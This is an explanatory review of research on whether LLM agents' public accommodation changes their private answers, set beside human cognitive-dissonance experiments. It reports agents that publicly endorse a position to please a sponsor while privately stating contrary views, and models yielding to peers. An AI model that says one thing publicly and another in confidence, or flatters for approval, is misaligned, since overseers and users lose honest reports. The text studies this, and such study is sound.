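# Does an AI agent's public accommodation gradually change its private stance?

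## Public statements and private stances in a language-model agent

A large language model writes by continuing the text it is given, and a language-model agent is such a model working through a conversation or task over many turns. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, placed two agents in a simulated company and had them debate a promotion. One agent, which had a sponsor to please, publicly endorsed the promotion. In a reply that the prompt described as confidential, it wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and that the evidence for promoting was still insufficient.

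The endorsement stays in the transcript, and the model reads it again before every later reply, including the confidential ones. Researchers call this kind of public move towards another party's position under social pressure "accommodation". Whether repeated accommodation gradually changes an agent's private stance is an open question. It can be stated fairly precisely, but that first requires explaining what the model reads, what counts as a "private" answer, and what else in the conversation could have changed that answer.

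### What the model reads before it answers

Training sets a model's weights, a large set of numbers that store the information it can use without looking anything up. *Parametric memory and context*, a beginners' lesson from Anthropic, calls this information parametric memory. The weights stay fixed during a conversation. The model's only other source of information is its context, the text it processes before producing its next output, including its own earlier outputs. If the same question gets different answers at turn one and turn ten, the cause is either the longer context or the randomness with which most systems pick each word.

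Only text carries over from one reply to the next. Anthropic's programming guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to Claude as stateless, meaning that the program running the agent resends the whole conversation with every request. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, so the program sends only what is new. Each reply "becomes part of a future input", according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

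The promotion debate ran on the same principle. At each turn the agent filled in a confidential survey, wrote a confidential remark, filled in a public survey and made a public statement, in that order. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues kept all four for analysis but added only the last to the transcript. In their notation, roughly,

history(t+1) = history(t) ‖ public statement(t)

where ‖ means "followed by". Every output, public or confidential, is a draw from the same fixed model, given the topic, the agent's role, a note on its relationship with the other party, the channel, and the history so far. By the fifth and last round, an agent that has gone along every time reads four endorsements of its own and none of its reservations. The remark about the sponsor probably shows this loop at work. The confidential reply comes first in each round, so the public alignment it describes in the past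 tense was presumably one from an earlier round, which the model had just reread.

Written-out reasoning can be dropped in the same way. Many models produce "thinking" before they reply. For the Claude models up to version 4.6, Anthropic describes an interface that keeps past replies but removes the thinking from past turns, except while a tool call is still under way.

The conversation history is text that a program sends to the model, so it may not be true. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier turns in Claude's name may be synthetic, and the model has no separate record to check them against. Researchers can use this to insert a statement the agent never made, or remove one it did make, and see whether the next answer changes.

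### What a private answer can and cannot show

A private answer is one an agent gives after being assured that nobody else in the conversation will see it. The same weights produce the private answer and the public statement, from almost the same context, but the prompt names a different audience. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues say that the private answer is "not a privileged readout of belief". Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Believed but Not Said*. They questioned agents privately after every round of a group discussion, and they define an agent's private belief as the answer it gives from its current context, which in their study held the agent's persona and the last five rounds of discussion.

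An agent's answer depends on how the question is worded. Huang and colleagues had three hostile agents push a false claim in a discussion with other agents. The researchers' standard question invited the other agents to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, and 58.8% of them ended with the false answer. When the researchers used the same transcripts but asked for each agent's own view, 53.1% did. The difference is small, but it comes from the question alone because the transcripts were the same.

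A sceptic could also suspect that the words "off the record" prompt the agent to express a different view, since people in the novels and news reports that models train on seldom go off the record to repeat what they have just said in public. The promotion study gives some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. When the prompt added no pressure, the agent's public and confidential positions differed on only about 3% of turns, so the framing alone rarely produced dissent.

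A gap between an agent's public and private answers shows that the audience affects what it says. If a later private answer differs from an earlier one, either something in the text between them had an effect or the answer varied by chance. Researchers can make both observations without taking a position on whether a language model believes anything.

### Compliance and internalization

The vocabulary for these patterns comes from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman. His *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) distinguished three processes by which people yield to influence. In a later summary, Kelman contrasted temporary, superficial changes with lasting ones that become part of a person's beliefs and values.

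Two of Kelman's three terms, compliance and internalization, have workable definitions for agents. Compliance is public agreement without a change in the private answer. Internalization, sometimes called private acceptance or conversion, is a change in the private answer that lasts after the pressure ends. Kelman's middle process, identification, describes people who adopt a position for the sake of a relationship with whoever holds it. The promotion agent complied. It would have internalized the endorsement if it had still recommended the promotion when asked for a candid assessment after the sponsor had left the story. A private answer that changes while the sponsor is still in the prompt fits neither definition, because nobody has yet checked whether the change lasts after the pressure ends.

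When an agent's weights never change, whatever moved its answer is in the context, so a fresh conversation about the same candidate would start from the old answer. An internalized position therefore lasts only while the transcript, or a summary or memory file made from it, stays in use. This hardly matters for a chat that ends after ten minutes, but it could matter for an agent that keeps one running record for weeks.

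### Three routes to a changed private answer

If the agent's private answer changes between the first round and the fifth, the text that could have changed it comes from three sources.

One route is the description of the social situation: who has power over whom, who will see the vote, and what happens afterwards. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave each model a preference for one fruit and reported that other participants preferred the other. Adding a sentence that names would appear beside the votes made four of the six models more likely to switch, even though the other participants' words stayed the same. Adding a sentence that the vote would affect a later evaluation made five more likely to switch. Bito and colleagues interpret this as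 normative influence, the wish to be accepted or avoid conflict, rather than informational influence, in which others' opinions serve as evidence about the right answer. The vote was public, so the experiment does not measure private answers. But when a model is asked a question in confidence, the description of the situation usually remains in the prompt, so it could still affect the answer.

Other speakers' words can change an agent's stance substantially, separately from the agent's own statements and even without a social setting. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines had no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check. When the lines were attributed to "a panel of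 expert professors", the figure rose to 79.4%. The model's own first answer was in the context in all of these conditions, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Others' words can also change an agent's private answer when it has conceded nothing publicly. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues ran with three hostile agents, the agent did not publicly endorse its false private answer in about two-thirds of the turns where it had one.

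The remaining route is the agent's own earlier statements. Only this route produces the effect in question, the own-statement effect, which is the part of a change in the private answer that the agent's own earlier words cause. It can run in either direction. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), models answered factual questions correctly and then faced three peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the questions when its first answer was visible in the transcript and on 89% when a placeholder hid it, so seeing its earlier answer helped it stay correct. Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often when its first answer was visible (90% against 71%). These are again stated answers, but they suggest that an agent's own words are not a negligible part of its context.

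The three routes fit into one line:

private log-odds = baseline + situation + others' words + own words

The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Zero means 50%, and negative values mean that the answer is the less likely one. The baseline is what the weights give for the bare question. An invented example, with numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic, has an agent whose private answer might be "promote":

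| Invented example | Adds | Log-odds so far | Probability of "promote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | -2.2 | 10% |
| Situation (the sponsor) | +0.8 | -1.4 | 20% |
| Others' words | +0.6 | -0.8 | 31% |
| Own words (past endorsements) | +0.5 | -0.3 | 43% |

Removing the agent's own endorsements from the transcript, while leaving the rest unchanged, lowers the private answer by 12 percentage points, from 43% to 31%.

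If the same 0.5 had been the only addition to the baseline, it would have raised the probability by only about 5 points, from 10% to 15%, because a given step in log-odds changes a probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Effects are added in log-odds because a step there has the same size wherever it starts, and no sum can push a probability above 100%.

Additivity is still a simplification. A sponsor in the prompt has little effect if nobody has said what the sponsor wants. An expert label needs lines to attach to, and it fits the scheme awkwardly because it belongs to the situation about as much as to the words. An endorsement could plausibly weigh more once the sponsor has thanked the agent for it. When the terms interact like this, the contribution of the agent's own words depends on the rest of the context, so one can report it only for that particular conversation.

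### Why before and after is not enough

Asking the agent privately before and after the debate measures how much its stance changed, but not how much of that change came from its own words. In the invented example, the two answers are 10% and 43%, a difference of 33 points, which is nearly three times what the agent's own words contributed. The final log-odds would be the same -0.3 if the situation had contributed 0.8, others' words 1.1 and the agent's own words nothing. Asking after every round does not help much, because each round adds statements from both the agent and the other party.

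Some changes in an agent's answers occur without any influence from others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, kept the questions on which the copies disagreed, and asked each copy to reconsider without telling it anything about the others. The model changed 37% of its answers. That figure does not generalize to all questions, because the model was already unsettled on these, but a before-and-after comparison would have counted every one of those changes as an effect of the conversation. The wording of the second request also matters. On a set of hard science questions, 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral instruction to answer again, and 16.7% changed after an explicit instruction to reconsider.

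Huang and colleagues compared agents that endorsed a false claim in public with agents that corrected it. All of them held the true answer beforehand and spoke first in their round, before any other agent could sway them in it. After the round, 27.8% of the agents that endorsed the false claim held it in private, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have changed their private answers, but the difference is equally consistent with those agents having already been closer to switching. Huang and colleagues say that showing a causal effect would take a controlled intervention.

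Removing the sponsor and rerunning the debate does not isolate the effect of the situation either. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues point out that a changed relationship changes what the agents say in public, and therefore the history that precedes every later turn. In their study, GPT-5.4 never privately took the other party's side when the prompt added no pressure, but did so on a third of turns when it expected to depend on that party in future. All three routes may have contributed to that increase.

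Comparing two contexts that differ only in the agent's own statements isolates the own-words term. One context is the final transcript, and the other is the same transcript with those statements blanked out or replaced. The agent gets the same private question in both. The isolation is imperfect because other participants' replies to the agent remain in the edited version. For example, a sponsor's "thank you for your support" would still be there after the agent's statement of support was removed. The comparison therefore measures the direct effect of the agent's words, but not their indirect effect through others' replies.

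### Opinion models with a public and a private side

Researchers who model the spread of opinion with equations have been giving people a public and a private opinion for some time, and their models differ on the very point at issue here. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, represent both as numbers on a scale and update the private one like this:

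new private opinion = λ × (w × current private opinion + weighted sum of neighbours' expressed opinions) + (1 − λ) × initial private opinion

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence, and w is the weight they give their own current opinion. Together, w and the neighbours' weights add up to 1. The person then expresses a blend of their new private opinion and the average of what their neighbours last expressed. The private opinion's share of that blend measures the person's resilience to pressure.

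In another example with invented numbers, someone starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone around them keeps saying 0, λ is 0.5, w is 0.4 and resilience is 0.3. After one round, their private opinion is 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and their expressed opinion is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.21. After the next round, their private opinion is 0.64, which is calculated without using the 0.21. In this model, a person's public statements can affect their private opinion only indirectly, through neighbours who hear them and shift.

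Gastner, Oborny and Gulyás (2018), in *Consensus time in a voter model with concealed and publicly expressed opinions*, make the opposite assumption. Each agent in their model has a public colour and a secret colour, each either red or blue. At random, and at a different rate for each event, an agent copies another agent's public colour, reveals its secret colour, or adopts its public colour as its secret one. The last of these, which they call internalization, is the only way a secret opinion can change. In a simplified version of the model, the chance that everybody ends up red is a weighted average of the initial red shares in public and in secret. The weight on the public share is i/(e + i), where i is the rate of internalization and e is the rate at which agents reveal their secret colour. If internalization is a quarter as fast as revealing, the public share gets a weight of one-fifth,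 so a group that starts 90% red in public and 10% red in secret has a 26% chance of ending up all red. *Opinion Dynamics in Two-Layer Networks with Hypocrisy* (2023) extends the model with links between close friends who tell each other what they really think, so an agent's secret opinion can change through its own words or its friends'.

In terms of the formula above, Ye and colleagues set the own-words term to zero, and Gastner and colleagues set everything else to zero. Experiments would have to show which is closer to the truth for a language model. Neither opinion model applies without adjustment, because both store the private opinion from one round to the next whether or not anybody voices it, and a language model stores no such number. Its closest equivalent to the initial opinion in the rule of Ye and colleagues is its weights, which supply the same baseline at every turn, however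 long the transcript has grown.

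## Human experiments on saying and believing

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people's public statements change what they think in private. The two kinds of opinion model differ on this point. Applying the results to language models requires further evidence, but the human studies are a useful starting point because researchers have modelled several AI experiments on them and psychologists have argued at length about what causes the change.

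### Paying people to call a dull task fun

Festinger and Carlsmith ran the best-known of these experiments with 71 male students at Stanford (*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, 1959). Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with 12 spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The tasks were only meant to give every student the same boring hour, but the experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and took notes so that they would seem to be the whole experiment.

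The experimenter then falsely told each student that the study compared people who came to the tasks without expectations, as the student had, with people who had first heard from a paid assistant that the tasks were fun. In two of the three groups, he pretended to be embarrassed and added that the assistant could not come that day. He offered students in one of these groups $1, and those in the other $20, to take the assistant's place by talking to the next participant and to stay on call in case the problem came up again.

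The "next participant" was a young woman who worked for the researchers. After the student made some positive remarks, the woman said a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it. Most students assured her that it was really very interesting. The control group waited in a room for about the same time and told nobody anything.

Finally, an interviewer who did not know each student's group asked him for his opinion of the tasks. Weeks before, the course instructor had announced that the psychology department would interview students about its experiments and wanted honest answers, so the students had little reason to connect the interview with the lie. On the way to the interview, the experimenter told every student, including those in the control group, that most people found the tasks interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith added this remark to help anyone who wanted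 to persuade himself that the tasks were interesting. All three groups therefore heard someone else praise the tasks, but only the two groups that lied had praised them to another person.

| Average rating, from -5 to +5 | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks were interesting and enjoyable | -0.45 | +1.35 | -0.05 |
| Would take part in a similar experiment | -0.62 | +1.20 | -0.25 |

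The students who lied for $1 rated the tasks 1.8 points more enjoyable than the control group did. Those who lied for $20 rated them only 0.4 points more enjoyable, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two paid groups was statistically significant for enjoyment, but not for willingness to take part again, where the ratings were more scattered. The groups hardly differed in how much they said they had learned about their own abilities, a question unrelated to the lie.

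These averages leave out 11 students. Five suspected that the payment was the real point of the experiment, three turned the job down, and two told the woman that the experiment was boring but they had to call it fun. The last asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. Of the six who were not excluded for suspicion, four were in the $1 group and two in the $20 group. Students who would not mislead her may have had the firmest opinions of the tasks, so leaving them out could have raised the $1 average a little.

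### Why the smaller payment had the larger effect

Leon Festinger had published his theory of cognitive dissonance two years earlier. It concerns a person who believes one thing and knows that he has publicly said the opposite. The two thoughts clash, which is unpleasant, and he looks for relief. He cannot take the statement back, but he can change his opinion. Anything that gave him a good reason to make the statement reduces the clash. Festinger and Carlsmith describe its size as a function of

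D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C is the sum of those that fit with it, such as the reward.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student's dislike of the tasks counts for 4. If $1 counts for 1 as a reason to lie, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If $20 counts for 12, the ratio is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. The theory therefore predicts the most change when the pressure is just enough to produce the statement, and less change as the pressure grows. If the same held for the agents in the promotion debate, an agent with a powerful sponsor would change its private view less than one that gave way to a gentle hint.

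A student could also reduce the conflict between what he said and what he believed by deciding that his lie had served important research. The $1 group rated the experiment's scientific value somewhat higher than the $20 group did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Three explanations

Two other theories also predict that people's attitudes will move towards what they have said.

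In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a theory he called self-perception, in which people work out their own attitudes partly as an outsider would, from what they do and the circumstances. Someone paid $20 to praise a task would probably have praised anything, so the praise is weak evidence of his opinion. If he did it for $1, he may well have meant it. Bem described the experiment to other people and had them guess how a student in it had rated the tasks. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the real ratings, although they had told no lie and had nothing to feel uncomfortable about.

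The other theory is self-persuasion. Irving Janis and Bert King had asked people to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. According to Festinger and Carlsmith's summary, the improvisers moved further towards that position than people who only heard the speech, or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had come up with new arguments and convinced themselves.

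| Theory | Why the attitude changes | Needs felt discomfort? | Effect of a larger reward | Effect of reading out someone else's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | The new attitude relieves the discomfort of having spoken against the old one | Yes | Less change | Some change, if the reader has no good excuse |
| Self-perception | The speaker infers an attitude from the statement and the circumstances | No | Less change | Little change if the reader was only following instructions |
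| Self-persuasion | The speaker's own arguments are convincing | No | None, unless the speaker argues harder or less hard | Little change |

Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations with the woman, which let them check whether the $1 group had simply argued harder. Two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored the transcripts for what the student said about the tasks, how convincing he was, and how much of the time he spent on the subject. The $20 group scored slightly higher on every measure, so self-persuasion does not explain the gap between the two payments. But the students had little opportunity to persuade themselves, because they talked for only two minutes and had a sheet of talking points.

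Dissonance and self-perception are harder to tell apart, since both predict that a small payment will change people's attitudes more than a large one. One way to separate them is to give people another explanation for any discomfort they feel. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a harmless pill before having them write an essay against their own view, and told some of them that the pill would make them tense. Those people did not shift towards the essay's position, presumably because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Dissonance theory predicts this result, but self-perception theory gives no reason for it.

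Of the three theories, only dissonance requires felt discomfort, so the other two could apply to a language model even if it feels nothing. A model that rereads its own endorsement might treat it as evidence of its position, which would resemble self-perception. If the endorsement included reasons, those reasons might persuade the model, as they might if someone else had written them. Researchers could distinguish these two effects by comparing endorsements with and without reasons.

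### The 2024 replication

From the 1960s on, most researchers switched from varying the reward to varying people's freedom of choice. The usual experiment asks students to write a short essay for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and just tells the others to write. Students who could have refused have less of an excuse for writing the essay, so dissonance theory predicts that their views of the policy will change more. Researchers have since run a free-choice test on GPT-4o.

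*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this prediction. It repeated a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had reported a very large effect with only ten people in each of three groups. The new study recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them.

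At most of the universities, the students read that a committee was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase, and these arguments would supposedly go to the committee. One of these groups had signed a form acknowledging that writing was voluntary. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other matters for future committees to look into. Most students had already given their opinion of the increase in a survey at least a week earlier.

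| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote on other matters, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The two groups that argued for the increase differed by 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the direction the theory predicts, and the margin of error rules out anything but a very small effect. Croyle and Cooper's result corresponded to a difference of 2.4 standard deviations.

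Students who had written an essay arguing for the policy supported it 0.46 points more than those who had written on other topics, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift was small, and the average student who argued for the policy was still firmly opposed to it. The students gave their ratings straight after writing, so the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasted.

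Support also rose by half a point among students who had not argued for the policy. Measuring only the change among those who had argued for it would therefore have put the essay's effect at a full point, nearly twice its actual size.

Vaidis and colleagues asked the students how they had felt while writing. Those who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the others. But among the students who argued for it after being reminded of their choice, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to it, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drove the change. This result is hard to interpret because the students were asked about their feelings after they were asked about the policy, and those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then.

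The extra discomfort seems to be weaker evidence against self-perception than the replication team suggest. A student can feel awkward about an essay and still infer an attitude from it, and the discomfort did not account for the change in attitude. Self-persuasion fits the results at least as well, since these students had spent several minutes thinking of reasons for the policy while the comparison group thought about something else. A group that copied out someone else's arguments would have helped separate the explanations.

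### The dispute over free choice

Several psychologists objected that the replication had not tested free choice properly. Members of the replication team discuss the main objections in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the "simply instructed" group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, in which case the two groups would not be expected to differ. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings from their low-choice groups, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

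Another reply, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024) by Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of their assigned group. The students who had argued against their own view moved towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not assign these feelings at random. Sleegers and colleagues note that someone who strongly opposes higher fees might both feel more constrained by the task and be harder to persuade.

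The critics also suggested that the pandemic, the length of the essays, or a short unrelated task at the beginning might have suppressed the effect. Sleegers and colleagues respond that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short unrelated task could remove would rarely appear in everyday life.

Their strongest argument is that the earlier studies were too small. They collected 104 studies that had used essays and varied people's freedom of choice, and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Reliably detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per group. The largest of the earlier studies had 70, and the pill experiment had ten. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published, so many positive results can accumulate even when the real effect is weak or absent.

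The 2024 replication did not repeat the $1 and $20 experiment, and Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. But Festinger and Carlsmith had only 20 students per group, and the idea behind their result, that a good excuse protects a private opinion, failed in the replication. The prediction that a powerful sponsor would protect an agent's private view therefore has weak support even in people. The finding that arguing for a position moves people a little towards it is much better supported.

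### Kelman's three processes

In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) examined when public agreement comes with private acceptance. The study had 246 seventh-grade pupils judge whether certain comic books were good reading for younger children. Most were expected to prefer superhero stories to jungle stories. A speaker then argued for the jungle stories, and the pupils wrote essays giving their own views. In one group, everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a reward. In another, only a few of those who agreed would get one. A control group had no reward for agreeing.

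Kelman (2006) summarizes the results in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, a retrospective on his own work. Pupils who were sure of the reward agreed with the speaker most often, but those with only a small chance of it showed the most attitude change on a questionnaire a week later. This looks like the $1 effect. However, Festinger and Carlsmith pointed out that the pupils could choose what to write, so the groups differed in which pupils had written in the speaker's favour as well as in the reward. Even among pupils who had not written in his favour, those with a small chance of the reward changed more, and written agreement cannot explain that difference.

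Kelman's explanation was that people respond silently while they write. Some think of reasons for what they are saying, which helps the new attitude spread to other situations. Others, especially under heavy pressure, think of objections or resent having to agree. On this account, two people can make the same public statement and end up with different private attitudes.

His 1958 experiment tested the distinction between compliance, identification and internalization. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The researchers presented one speaker as controlling resources that the students needed, another as attractive, another as credible, and the last as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would be able to see the answers to one of them. The speaker could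 not see the answers to another, but was still on the students' minds. For the third, the speaker could not see the answers and was no longer on the students' minds.

The powerful speaker influenced the students' answers only when he could see them, which Kelman called compliance. The attractive speaker also influenced answers given without surveillance, but only while the students had the speaker in mind. Kelman called this identification. The credible speaker influenced answers in all three conditions, which Kelman called internalization.

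Kelman's model describes compliance, identification and internalization as three separate processes, each with its own cause, though people often read them as stages that deepen from one to the next. Kelman started from the simpler contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, and added identification to cover cases such as ideological conversion, in which beliefs do change but still depend on outside support. The equivalent of identification in an agent would be a private answer that changes while the relationship with the sponsor is in the prompt and reverts once it is removed.

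The same person can comply at first and internalize later. Kelman's 1953 article opens with people who conform outwardly and then "gradually internalize these norms", and others who conform but never internalize them. He wanted to know what makes the difference. In his later model, repeated compliance is not enough to produce internalization. Someone who agrees with a powerful speaker, however often, has a reason to agree only while the speaker is watching. To agree in private, they need another reason, such as coming to think that the speaker knows the subject. Kelman also saw a parallel with research on groups, in which majorities tend to produce compliance and minorities tend to produce internalization.

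### When people adapt a message to their audience

In the experiments described so far, the Stanford students told a stranger an outright lie, and the essay writers had instructions about which side to take. An agent that accommodates a sponsor often adapts to its listener in a milder, more ordinary way, such as by stressing a candidate's strengths and leaving out a weakness. The closest human equivalent is research on "saying is believing", which E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes began in 1978.

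Higgins and Rholes had participants read a description of a man whose behaviour could be interpreted in more than one way, for example as persistent or as stubborn. The participants then described him in writing to someone who supposedly either liked or disliked him. As people usually do, they wrote more flattering descriptions for a reader who liked him. Later, Higgins and Rholes asked them to recall the original text as accurately as they could and to say what they thought of the man. Both their recall and their opinion leaned towards the description they had written, and this tendency grew stronger with time.

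Other participants learned the listener's opinion but did not write a description. Their memory and opinion of the man did not shift in the same way. This comparison nearly separates the effect of people's own words from the effect of knowing what someone else thinks, but writing also made the first group spend more time on the material with the listener in mind.

Gerald Echterhoff, with Higgins and others, later repeated the basic finding and showed that adapting a message is not enough to change the speaker's memory. In experiments published in 2005, German students adapted their descriptions to both German and Turkish listeners, but their memory shifted only when the listener was German. A 2008 series of experiments varied the reason for adapting. People's memory shifted toward their message when they wanted to reach a shared understanding with the listener, but not when they adapted the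 message to earn money, to be entertaining or to satisfy an obvious demand, even though they changed it at least as much in those cases.

Echterhoff and his colleagues attribute this to "shared reality". People who want to understand the man, and who regard the listener as a good judge, treat the description they and the listener can both accept as a better account of what he is like. People who only want to please the listener have no reason to do so. This explanation resembles Kelman's contrast between a credible speaker and one who controls resources, and it does not depend on discomfort. By this reasoning, an agent that flatters a sponsor purely for its career should be less likely to come to believe what it says than one that defers to a colleague it respects.

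### When private attitudes follow public words

The evidence that saying something changes belief is strongest when people produce the content themselves. In Janis and King's experiments, improvised speeches changed more speakers' minds than prepared ones. Writing an essay had a small but clear effect in the 2024 replication, by far the largest study. An agent that writes a paragraph arguing for a promotion is closer to producing its own content than one that only votes yes.

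The speaker's reason for agreeing also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. Kelman's experiments and those on shared reality suggest that people's private attitudes move toward what they say when they treat the other party's view as information about the subject, and much less when they only want a reward or approval. Dissonance theory also predicts less change when people are rewarded, because the reward gives them an excuse for what they said. The failure of the free-choice effect weakens the dissonance explanation but does not count against the one based on information, because feeling free to refuse to write an essay is different from trusting the person who asks for it.

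Saying something should also be more likely to change what a person believes when their original view is weak or the facts are open to interpretation. Bem expected people to infer their views from their own behaviour mainly when they had little else to go on, and Higgins and Rholes used deliberately ambiguous descriptions. A judgement about whether a colleague deserves promotion leaves more room for this effect than a question with a known answer.

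Delay is the condition that is hardest to apply to an agent. Higgins and Rholes found a stronger shift after a delay, probably because people forgot details of the original text and relied more on their own version of it. A model with the whole transcript in its context still has access to the original evidence at every turn. If a summary omits that evidence but keeps the agent's public description, the agent is in much the same position as a person who remembers only what they said.

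None of these experiments tested repeated accommodation. The Stanford students had one conversation, the essay writers wrote once, and the participants in the 1978 experiment described one man to one listener. Psychologists have shown that a single statement can shift a private attitude slightly, but these experiments don't show whether a fifth statement would shift it as much as the first.

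## Models that argue a side and then rate the subject

Researchers can run the essay experiment almost unchanged on a language model by asking it in a chat for an essay and then for an opinion. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, write essays about Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. GPT-4o's training data presumably included every common argument for and against him, so writing one more essay should have made little difference to its view.

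### Two essays about Putin

The first study consisted of 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024. In 50 of them, the researchers asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words on whether Putin was a good or a bad leader. They told it that it was free to choose the side, but that they already had some essays against him and needed more in his favour. In another 50, they said they needed more essays against him. In the remaining 50, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

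The next message introduced an "unrelated task". It told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. GPT-4o then rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could influence another. They had noticed that GPT-4o rated Putin higher on some accounts and days than on others, so they always ran one conversation of each kind together.

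GPT-4o's average rating of Putin's leadership was 3.9 after the control essay, 4.7 after a favourable essay and 3.2 after a critical one. A rating of 4 means "neither good nor bad", so the favourable essay moved the average above neutral and the critical essay moved it further below. The other ratings also rose after a favourable essay and fell after a critical one, though the rating for vision rose by only 0.1 points, which could be due to chance.

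For the main analysis, Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one standardized score, on which 0 is the average of all conversations. They reported differences as Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

The favourable group averaged 1.04 and the critical group -1.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 within each group. The difference of 2.07 is about 3.8 standard deviations, or a Cohen's d of 3.8. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve within each group, a random conversation from the favourable group would score higher than one from the critical group more than 99% of the time.

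Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as far larger than those in human studies, but d exaggerates the contrast because it divides the shift in ratings by their standard deviation. In a human study, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it reflects only how much one model's answers vary when someone asks again, and this smaller spread gives a larger d. In raw points, a favourable essay raised GPT-4o's leadership rating by 0.8 on a seven-point scale, while the students in the 2024 replication moved by 0.46 on a nine-point scale. The model's shift is still larger, but by much less than the d values suggest.

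### Adding an order to write

The researchers preregistered the second study, which had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half the conversations repeated the free-choice wording. In the other half, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write in favor of Putin, against him, or about the normal distribution.

| Essay | Ordered: average score (SD) | Ordered: d against control | Free choice: average score (SD) | Free choice: d against control |
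|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 (0.41) | 2.0 | 1.24 (0.40) | 2.7 |
| Control | -0.10 (0.53) | | 0.01 (0.50) | |
| Against Putin | -0.91 (0.65) | 1.4 | -1.08 (0.68) | 1.8 |

Most of the effect appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice of side. The gap between the favourable and critical groups was 1.76 (d = 3.2) when the model was assigned a side and 2.32 (d = 4.2) when it could nominally choose, so the gap without choice was about three-quarters as large.

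Choice made a clear difference after favourable essays (d = 0.98) and a small one after critical essays (d = 0.25). Lehr and colleagues argue that the second figure is misleadingly low because scores in the control group were also slightly higher under free choice. Measured against that baseline, choice strengthened the effect of both kinds of essay about equally. But the difference between the control groups was so small that it could be due to chance.

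The effect of choice also varied between questions. On leadership, choice strengthened the influence of both essays. On Putin's impact on Russia, it strengthened only the favourable essay's influence, and on economic policy only the critical essay's. It did not strengthen either essay's influence on the question about vision.

### From choice to a self

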